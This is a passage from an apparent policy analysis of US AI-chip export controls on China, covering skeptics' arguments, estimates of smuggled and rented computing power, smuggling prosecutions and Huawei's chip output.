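- The model is a "mixture of experts", in which only some parts work on any given token, so each token takes less arithmetic.
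- Much of the training used 16-bit numbers, which chips process faster than 32-bit ones.
- Software called DeepSpeed divided the model's weights among many chips, so no single chip had to hold them all.
- The chips read one another's memory directly, which reduced waiting.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers can overcome a limit on chip performance with better software. But they don't report how many H20s Tencent used or for how long, so their example doesn't show how much computing power the software saved. They also say the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its arithmetic speed is only about 15 percent of the H100's, so Tencent may have needed a great many of them.

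The DeepSeek example has a different weakness, because the company's success is partly evidence that the 2022 rule's threshold was badly drawn. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, notes that DeepSeek worked with H800s. Nvidia could sell that chip to China only because of the rule's link-speed condition.

The best reply to the efficiency argument is that better methods also help whoever has more chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an "access effect", which makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach, from a "performance effect", which lets the same spending buy better performance. Suppose an American developer has 10 units of computing power and a Chinese one has 1, and a new algorithm makes every unit ten times as productive for both. The Chinese developer can now build what the American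 could build before, but the American still has ten times as much computing power, the equivalent of 100 units to the Chinese developer's 10.

This reply assumes that both sides can use the new methods, and Tencent's were hardly secret, since Google introduced the 16-bit number format and Microsoft wrote DeepSpeed. Efficiency gains may even favor the side with more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the most important past improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests how skeptics might answer. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they kept making their runs larger. If so, a country short of chips for years might find methods that suit small ones.

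### When a lead stops mattering

The skeptics' case is stronger for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s. A country with ten times the computing power gains almost nothing on that task.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare a developer on a fixed budget with one whose spending grows exponentially, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. If the measure of performance has an upper limit, as an exam score does, the gap eventually shrinks to zero. If it has no limit, the gap generally lasts unless performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, which is extremely slow.

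Two models can score almost the same on single questions but differ widely on long tasks. By the paper's rough estimate, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation, so ten times as much would cut errors by about 30 percent. Suppose a Chinese model gets 2 percent of steps wrong, and an American model trained with ten times the computation gets 1.4 percent wrong. On a test of single questions, they would score 98 and 98.6 percent, and few users would notice the difference. But if a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the Chinese model would finish 13 percent of jobs and the American one 24 percent, assuming that mistakes are independent.

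The efficiency argument is convincing against the aim of denying China some fixed ability, such as recognizing faces, because any fixed ability takes less computing power to reach over time. It is much less convincing against the aim of keeping a lead, because skeptics then have to show either that the useful abilities have ceilings or that Chinese developers have methods Americans can't copy. Neither seems likely for long autonomous tasks, or for contests such as cyberattack and defense, where a slightly better model may win.

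### More rules than inspectors

The second argument is that the rules have become harder to enforce. Each extension since 2022 has closed a gap in earlier rules, but a buyer's ultimate owner and a data center's customers are harder to check than a chip's speed and destination. The June 2026 controls on two Anthropic models went further, requiring a license before any foreign person anywhere could receive them, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

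*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend on abilities they don't give officials: confirming who is using a chip after its sale, detecting diversion through other countries, and stopping restricted users from getting equivalent computing power through the cloud.

BIS is a small agency for the work of enforcing these controls. Its head, Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), that it had 299 enforcement positions and 25 enforcement officials overseas to cover every product it controls. He called its enforcement resources "spread too thin" and asked for 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. The whole agency had $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. By comparison, a single data center project for ByteDance in Malaysia was to cost more than $2.5 billion,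 according to the Internet Governance Project, a Georgia Tech research group that opposes the controls.

Licensing has slowed too. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the administration, wrote that BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. She also wrote that BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, compared with 465 entries in 2023. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation republished by Transport Topics, found that BIS had lost 19 percent of its staff since 2024. The staff losses may have contributed to the slowdown, but the investigation also cites a person familiar with the agency who blamed part of the decline in licensing on a 43-day government shutdown and a drop in applications. All of this came before the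 November rule, which requires licenses for many more shipments.

Wider rules also need more help from foreign governments and give them more reason to object. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that Malaysia was on track to become the world's third-largest data center country when the Diffusion Rule threatened its supply of chips. Chatham House says Washington's reversals make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. According to Transport Topics, the BIS office created to work with allies on export controls had no staff.

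### Cheaper ways to check

Supporters of the controls answer that the government could enforce them more strictly if it chose to. BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that the United States could reduce chip smuggling to negligible levels if it had the political will.

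Avellar and Grunewald give the most detailed version of this reply in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). They look for checks that the government could introduce in about a year without hiring many more officials. One check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. If a server in Singapore gets a signed answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometers, because no signal travels faster than light. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow network could also delay an answer, but officials could use slow answers to decide which chips to investigate.

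This check is harder to fool than a visit. American prosecutors allege that smugglers linked to the server maker Supermicro showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels after shipping the real ones to China. But the check doesn't work while chips sit in a warehouse, and it can't show who is using them. For rented chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing cloud companies' records, though they rate such audits as only moderately effective.

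The enforcement argument therefore describes 2026 well but is weaker as a prediction. Location checks could make smuggling much harder, though remote access will probably remain difficult to police. Skeptics will be right in the long run only if new gaps keep opening faster than inexpensive checks can close them.

Controls on chips are also harder to enforce than controls on the tools that make them. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, points out that chips are made by the millions and are easy for smugglers to hide. Chipmaking tools are heavy, few in number and hard to install or maintain, so a person can doubt that chip controls work and still support controls on tools.

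### Using AI widely

The third argument is that the controls protect the wrong advantage. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power from widely useful technologies, such as electricity, more by spreading them through the economy than by inventing them. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools across many industries. Ding applied this argument to AI in an interview with EIG, *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024).

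The Internet Governance Project uses Ding's work to argue against the controls. On this view, being a year behind does China little harm if its factories and hospitals put AI to work sooner. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Beijing is pursuing AI as a general-purpose technology, not trying to build a machine with general human-level intelligence.

The most direct reply is that widespread use of AI also requires chips. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, then a vice president of Tencent's cloud business, who said in May 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap in AI adoption between the two countries in the short term. Tencent has since said that inference needs surprisingly few domestic chips, which weakens this reply, at least for one large company.

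Chip controls do even less to stop the spread of Chinese AI abroad. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, a company in Brazil can run it without any chips from China. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help these models spread.

Ding's history is a less reliable guide if AI speeds up its own development, as Alperovitch expects, because electricity didn't design better power stations. The Internet Governance Project denies that there is a race to superintelligence with a finish line, but Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, puts self-improving AI at the center of the debate over technology controls.

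Even if Ding is right about AI, the controls may still be worth keeping. Chhabra (2025), a supporter of controls, told senators that the United States is competing both to build the best models and to spread its technology worldwide.

### What skeptics would do instead

| Skeptic | Alternative | Would keep chip controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatham House | Limits agreed with allies on large training runs, on the queries users can run and on access through the cloud | Yes, as one layer |
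| CSIS (Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell) | Public money for research, chipmakers and training engineers | Yes, for the most advanced technology |
| Gupta and colleagues | Benchmarks for dangerous uses, and close monitoring of Chinese papers and code | Not broad ones |
| Internet Governance Project | Competition by American companies in world markets | Opposes the current approach |

Chatham House complains that enforcement is leaky, yet its proposal would give officials more to check. It argues that evading several layers at once is harder than evading one. The plan from Gupta and colleagues would be easier to run. The government would train models on limited hardware to estimate what Chinese developers could achieve, which would inform policy but not restrict anyone.

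In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) again favors combining narrower restrictions with investment. A ban covering only military buyers would be narrower still, but an unlisted company could rent its chips to the army.

The United States could also negotiate with Beijing. Huxiu's *美国的对华出口限制，已经失效？* (2026), a Chinese translation of an analysis by Chris Clague of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, argues that the controls deprived Washington of leverage it could have gained from China's dependence on American technology. Clague wants a full review of their costs and benefits. Any agreement would still need to be verified. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using the same checks to monitor an international agreement on AI.

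The Internet Governance Project largely shares Nvidia's view that American leadership depends on selling worldwide. The other skeptics have less reason to favor sales to China. Public research money could replace some of the revenue lost in China, and the efficiency argument counts against selling, because if better software lets China do more with each chip, every H200 it receives is more useful to it.

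### The facts in dispute

The case for strict controls needs all of its premises to hold, but a skeptic can be right on the strength of just one of these:

- Chinese developers can reach the abilities that matter with the chips they can get, and developers with more chips gain little from being further ahead.
- Gaps in the rules open faster than BIS, chipmakers and foreign governments can close them, even with more money and better technology.
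- AI's benefits come mainly from widespread use, China has enough computing power for that, and self-improving AI doesn't make a short lead decisive.

The skeptics' case also depends on what counts as "long". Chan told Congress that the controls had "bought us some time", according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*. Someone who wants three years to prepare for more powerful AI could support the controls even if they agree with a skeptic's forecast that the controls will fail in five.

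## How much controlled computing power reaches China

Critics and supporters of the controls disagree about what the leaks prove, and neither side knows how large the leaks are. Published estimates differ severalfold, partly because they measure different things.

A Chinese developer can get American computing power in three ways. It can buy chips that the rules allow, with a license if the sale needs one. It can rent chips in another country, which was lawful in many cases before November 2026. Or it can buy chips that someone moved to China without the required license. Only the third is smuggling. A chip rented in Malaysia never enters China, so customs records can't show who uses it.

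The unit of measurement also affects how legal sales compare with smuggling. Most estimates use H100-equivalents, which divide a chip's arithmetic speed by that of an H100. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, equal to about 220,000 H100s. An H20 has 15 percent of an H100's speed, so China imported nearly 1.5 million of them. The group estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled into China through 2025. Most were H100s or better, so together they equal about 660,000 H100s. China therefore bought about three times as many H20s as smuggled chips, but got about three times as much computing power from the smuggled ones. Licensed H200s had added little by November because many approved chips had not shipped.

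### Estimates of smuggling

Smuggling seems to have been minor at first. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would enter China that year. Chinese companies had little reason to pay smugglers while they could lawfully buy the A800 and H800, which BIS did not restrict until October 2023. Allen told a House committee in 2025 that, according to industry sources, H100s were being smuggled on a large scale by early 2024 (*Written Testimony*). He also cited journalists who interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

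CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Based on the stock that sellers claimed to have, the total would be around 100,000 H100s. They called these data "patchy and likely unreliable", since sellers can exaggerate and two sellers can advertise the same chips. The 2024 estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. The second number is barely known, and the CNAS range for it, which Epoch AI adopted, runs from 204 to 12,000.

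Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. One updates the CNAS method and gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The other starts from cases that prosecutors or journalists have made public. A simplified version goes like this:

1. The public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, including 141,000 from the Supermicro case and 111,000 from Megaspeed.
2. Some of those chips may never have reached China. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the rest leaves about 190,000.
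3. Taking off a fifth for false or exaggerated reports leaves about 150,000.
4. If only a quarter of smuggling ever comes to light, the true total is four times that, or about 600,000.

The group's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this method. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate used in the last step. With a rate of 80 percent, the simplified total falls to 190,000, and with 10 percent it rises to 1.5 million. These totals nearly match the published range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The group chose its central rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling.

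| Estimate | What it counts | Central figure | Range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Sales per vendor are barely known |
| ChinaTalk, as Epoch AI reports it | Smuggling through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Projects 2025 from the CNAS figure |
| Epoch AI | Smuggling through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Detection rate is a guess |

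The last two estimates both build on the first, so they don't independently confirm it. The three agree mostly because they start from similar assumptions.

### Estimates of renting

Rented computing power is even harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025, of which about 9 million were available to rent. The 9 million is the most that all customers together could rent, and China's share must be much smaller.

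According to Grunewald's 2026 figure, smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI, which leaves out rentals, estimates that roughly a third of the computing power inside China is smuggled. If both are right, Chinese companies rent almost as much computing power as they have smuggled. For example, suppose China has 3 units at home, 1 of them smuggled, and rents 1 more abroad. Then 2 of its 4 units are smuggled or rented. This comparison is rough because the two estimates may not cover the same period, but it suggests that a policy aimed only at smugglers would miss about half of the computing power China gets through smuggling and renting.

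### What customs records can show

Researchers can look for smuggling in trade statistics without relying on smugglers or prosecutors. Suppose a factory in Taiwan sells a $400,000 server to a company in Malaysia, which sends it on to China. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia because it lists where goods are shipped. China records an import from Taiwan because it lists where goods were made. China's reported imports from Taiwan will therefore exceed Taiwan's reported exports to China by $400,000. A server that is legal to sell to China would create the same gap if it took the same route.

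Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. They acknowledge that some mismatch is normal and that the customs category includes ordinary servers. The ratio proves little, because a small amount of direct trade would make it high even if every indirect sale were legal.

They therefore look at prices. Dividing value by units for the Indonesian and Malaysian trade gives an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. They write that only one type of chip costs that much, but no single chip does. The price fits a server with eight recent AI chips. It is also well above the prices in some known cases, such as an American prosecution involving 750 servers worth about $170 million, or $227,000 each.

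Unit prices are good evidence that most of the money is going into AI hardware, since ordinary servers cost a small fraction of $400,000. They are much weaker evidence of quantity, because customs officers may count either a single server or a whole rack costing millions as one unit. A few racks among many ordinary servers could therefore produce the same average. Prices also don't show which chip is inside, whether the seller had a license or whether the equipment stayed in China.

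*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The origin rule cannot explain this gap in the same way, because China should list a server made in Taiwan under Taiwan even if it came through Malaysia. False paperwork could explain it. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers, worth RM52.9 million, declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar case in October. But lawful sales of Malaysian-made servers through a third place would also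 leave a gap, so the trade data are consistent with smuggling but don't prove it.

Customs records also help estimate totals. According to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, Epoch AI can trace shipments because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the computing power added since 2022 at about 10 percent, including its own chips. Its share by number of chips is higher, at 18 percent, because China relies on weaker chips.

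### The claim of 1.5 gigawatts

Nanos and colleagues made the largest recent claim, and the hardest to check, in December 2026, when they wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Because that figure measures the electricity the chips draw, the amount of computing power depends on the model. 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 1.1 million H100s, or about 800,000 B200s, which draw nearly two kilowatts each with cooling and would together have the computing power of 1.8 million H100s.

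The method compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number in known data centers outside China, and treats much of the shortfall as diverted. This avoids guessing a detection rate. However, it depends on a nearly complete list of the world's data centers, and any chip in a warehouse or an unlisted building counts as missing.

The firm finds at least $11 billion of relevant trade in public statistics for 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would buy about 220,000 chips, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the claimed total. The rest must come from earlier years or from data that only the firm and its subscribers can see. The firm thinks the largest source is re-exports from the United States, but the public part of its article doesn't document this. Its estimate of 1.5 gigawatts doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch AI's, which stops at the end of 2025. Still, the estimate is best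 treated as a well-informed firm's opinion until outsiders can check it.

### What prosecutors have alleged

Criminal cases are more specific, though few have been tested at trial. On March 19, 2026, American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two colleagues. *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from the British research institute BISI, summarizes the accusation that the three diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through intermediaries in 2024 and 2025.

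The indictment is more precise than that summary. In Epoch AI's reading, the $2.5 billion is what Supermicro sold to a front company. Prosecutors give a figure for the servers that reached China only for April and May 2025, when they say $510 million worth arrived. They also say that most of what the front company ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. Writing that Supermicro employees "smuggled $2.5 billion of chips into China" presents the largest figure in an unproven accusation as a fact about deliveries.

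BISI also describes three arrests later that month over the order for 750 servers, in which the buyers allegedly signed false statements that the equipment was not for China. The firmest figure is much smaller, at 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, and comes from a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 suspicious chip shipments over three years, worth about $13.4 million in total. These findings are valuable because they identify actual buyers and shipments, but they are almost no help in estimating how many restricted chips reach China, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned by name, and smugglers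 have a strong incentive to leave the names out.

### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company, matters more to the estimates than any other except Supermicro's. According to a Bloomberg count cited by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia's inspectors cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so are known as Megaspeed's "missing" chips. No court or agency has publicly found that they went to China, and some could have been in storage or at sites the inspectors didn't visit.

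In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire raises a separate question about who controlled Megaspeed. Citing the New York Times, he writes that the company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore entity. Three weeks before the transfer, BIS had barred unlicensed sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it won Alibaba as its main customer and later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips.

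Megaspeed could therefore have broken the rules in two ways. If the missing chips went to China, that was smuggling. If Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, its purchases needed a license even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. But if it was a genuine Singapore company that kept its chips outside China and rented them to Alibaba, it may have done nothing illegal.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said inspections by BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that American officials carried out an in-person check in Singapore in June 2025, and Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) says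 the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore is separately investigating the company for suspected fraud.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that same month, but Megaspeed then imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg finding reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). McGuire suspects the chips came from other Nvidia customers. If so, Nvidia's refusal to sell to a suspicious buyer does little unless the server makers also refuse.

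### What Jensen Huang has said

In May 2025, Huang told reporters in Taiwan that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, and Tom's Hardware attributed almost the same words to Nvidia. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to McGuire, Huang said he probably became aware of possible smuggling around 2025.

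The May statement was hard to defend even then, because journalists had been publishing interviews with smugglers for nearly a year. Huang's answer of "around 2025" doesn't show whether he knew better at the time.

In his written statement, Huang made the narrower claim that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That could be true even if smuggling were enormous, because much of Nvidia's hardware reaches users through server makers and resellers. In the hearing he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He did not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. In a closed House interview two days earlier, he had said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, by the committees' count in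 PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). His testimony is good evidence that smuggling exists, since it runs against his company's interest, but it doesn't show how much there is.

### Inspectors and location checks

The small size of BIS's enforcement staff affects estimates of smuggling as well as the smuggling itself. Epoch AI's public cases include only smuggling that an investigator or journalist found, so a larger agency would uncover more even if the true amount stayed the same. A rise in prosecutions after a budget increase would therefore not show that smuggling had increased.

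Smugglers can also fool inspectors. Allen cites a December 2024 investigation that found smugglers copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection.

The Chip Security Act is meant to make such visits less important. As introduced in May 2025, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported advanced chips and would make sellers report credible signs of diversion. It is attached to the annual defense bill, which was awaiting final votes in early December.

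The usual proposal is the timing check described earlier. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. A smuggler could put another computer next to the server to answer for the chip, but that computer wouldn't have the key. It would have to forward the number to the real chip and wait for the signed reply, and the delay would reveal the substitution.

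The check can fail in several ways. Someone who extracts the key can produce quick answers from anywhere. Near a border, normal network delays are larger than the difference in response time between one side and the other. A chip that doesn't answer may be in China, in a crate or switched off, so a missing answer matters only if the rules attach a consequence to it. Smugglers also won't install the software if installation is left to the owner. Nvidia announced its own monitoring software in December 2025 and described it as optional. In his Senate statement, Huang said the company had since deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but he did not say how many chips used it.

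### What would settle the size of the leak

McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centers. A full count would take years, but a random sample might be enough. If auditors picked 400 servers from the sales records for Southeast Asia and couldn't find 40 of them, the share missing from the whole region would probably be between 7 and 13 percent. This method wouldn't require guessing how much smuggling goes undetected. However, the auditors would need permission from the host governments and a way to recognize dummy servers, and some of the missing servers would turn out to be somewhere other than China.

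The evidence on rented chips is in cloud companies' customer records. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without some requirement to identify customers. The November 2026 rule should provide some of that information, because data centers now need licenses to keep serving large Chinese customers.

The Supermicro case could also narrow the range if it establishes how many servers reached China. In the simplified calculation above, using $2.5 billion instead of $510 million changes the estimate of all smuggling by about 360,000 H100-equivalents.

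## Whether China can make enough chips itself

Smuggled and rented chips would matter much less if Chinese factories could make enough good ones. The United States has tried to prevent that by restricting China's access to chipmaking tools, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and foreign foundries. On current estimates, Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, with less than 4 percent of the computing power.

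### Printing fine circuits with older machines

A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that make advanced chips use 193 nanometers. No Chinese company has been able to buy an EUV machine, so SMIC makes its best chips with DUV.

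SMIC does this by repeated patterning. A DUV machine can't print lines 40 nanometers apart in one exposure, but it can print every other line, 80 nanometers apart, and then print the lines in between. Each extra pass takes machine time, and the passes have to line up to within a few nanometers or the chip fails. SMIC has reached the "7-nanometer class" this way, though that name is a marketing label and isn't the size of any part of the chip. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometers this decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

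The October 2022 rule required licenses for American tools going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and restricted Americans from working for those factories. But the factories' lithography machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking tools in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines that September.

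These measures have never matched the American ones exactly. The United States usually exempts Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from its own rules because their governments have separate controls. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) says that the allied rules often follow six months later or not at all, and that Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth of tools. It also says that in September 2025 ASML could still ship its NXT:1980, a DUV machine that can make 7-nanometer-class chips, to China, even to some SMIC sites.

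To close the gap, the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would give allied governments 150 days to adopt the American controls before the United States restricts their toolmakers itself. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told his parliament in November that the bill went "way too far" and that he would ask the American administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). As of December 9, the defense bill containing the act was still awaiting final votes.

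One problem with a 150-day deadline is that it gives Chinese buyers five months to stockpile. They needed only one month to stockpile memory chips.

### Memory and foreign foundries

BIS announced its controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and gave companies until December 31 to comply fully. Between those dates, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of the memory, by Patel and colleagues' count, and China ended up with about 13 million in all. Huawei's 910C chip needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of them.

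Huawei also bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through an intermediary called Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei got more than 2.9 million dies this way. Dies are the individual pieces of silicon that go into a chip, and a 910C contains two. Much of what looked like Chinese production in 2024 and 2025 was therefore Chinese assembly of Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory.

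The foundry rule of January 2025 came out soon after this affair. The November 2026 rule made the foundry rule's presumption about advanced chips harder to overcome when BIS hasn't approved or authorized the designer. Morrison Foerster explains that the remaining ways to overcome it depend on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese designer should gain less by setting up a subsidiary in a third country.

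A stricter presumption achieves little unless the government enforces it. In August 2026 a member of the House was still asking the government to enforce the Biden-era version, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Patel and colleagues believe that shell companies were still getting TSMC to make network switches and data-center processors for Huawei in 2025. If they are right, Huawei can reserve more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips.

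### Estimates of Huawei's output

Estimates for 2025 differed by a factor of four, and those for 2026 differ by even more. The last column of the table converts each estimate into H100-equivalents, counting a 910C as 0.79 of an H100 and the newer Ascend 950 as about half of one.

| Source and date | Estimate for 2026 | Assumption | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 chips | Only Chinese-made HBM | 200,000 to 240,000 |
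| Bloomberg, September 2025 | Up to 1.6 million dies, including those in 600,000 910Cs | Huawei's plans, according to people familiar with them | about 630,000 |
| McGuire, December 2025, median case | 1 million chips | High end of public estimates | about 650,000 |
| McGuire, December 2025, aggressive case | 2 million chips | Double the median case | about 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million chips | All sources of memory, including smuggling | 880,000 |

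Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million dies, reported in RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*, would yield at most 1 million chips, fewer than Epoch AI's 1.5 million. The 600,000 910Cs would use 1.2 million of the dies, leaving enough for at most 400,000 other chips.

The lowest forecast was wrong about the total but nearly right about memory. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to support 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, and Epoch AI now thinks it will support about 240,000. The two estimates aren't independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for Chinese memory production. Huawei made up much of the difference in the total by designing a chip, the 950PR, that apparently doesn't need HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses memory closer to the slower kind in phones and laptops, and counts 750,000 of these chips in its total. Another 430,000 are 910Cs made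 with stockpiled or smuggled memory.

The latest optimistic report doesn't give much higher numbers. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a Chinese summary of brokers' research from November 30, repeats the figure of 750,000 950PRs as a target for the year. According to the summary, the better version, the 950DT, will be available in volume only at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. Epoch AI's total includes 320,000 950DTs, so it may be somewhat high.

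Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer than Huawei, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026. But it also needs SMIC's wafers, as Tom's Hardware points out, and HBM, so its chips partly replace Huawei's rather than adding to China's total.

### Multiplying chips by performance

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. By count, then, Huawei makes about a quarter as many. Computing power gives a very different answer:

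- **Huawei:** 430,000 910Cs × 0.79 + 1,070,000 950s × 0.505 ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents
- **Nvidia:** 5,900,000 chips × 3.9 ≈ 23,000,000 H100-equivalents

Huawei's share falls from 25 percent to 3.8 percent when measured by total arithmetic speed instead of number of chips, because its average chip is 0.59 times as fast as an H100 and Nvidia's is 3.9 times as fast as an H100. Huawei nearly doubled its output in 2026, but that doesn't show it was catching up, because many of the new chips are 950s, which are weaker than the 910C, and Nvidia's chips keep getting faster.

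H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C about 60 percent as good as an H100 in practice, so counting it as 0.79 of an H100 is probably generous. Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which matters more than arithmetic for some kinds of inference. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about half a percent of Nvidia's arithmetic capacity in 2026 but 1.4 percent of its memory bandwidth. Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by wiring thousands of them together. This can make a cluster more useful, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips, and McGuire calculates that even on aggressive assumptions Huawei could build only about six hundred of its 8,192-chip systems by 2027.

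### Why the newer chip is weaker

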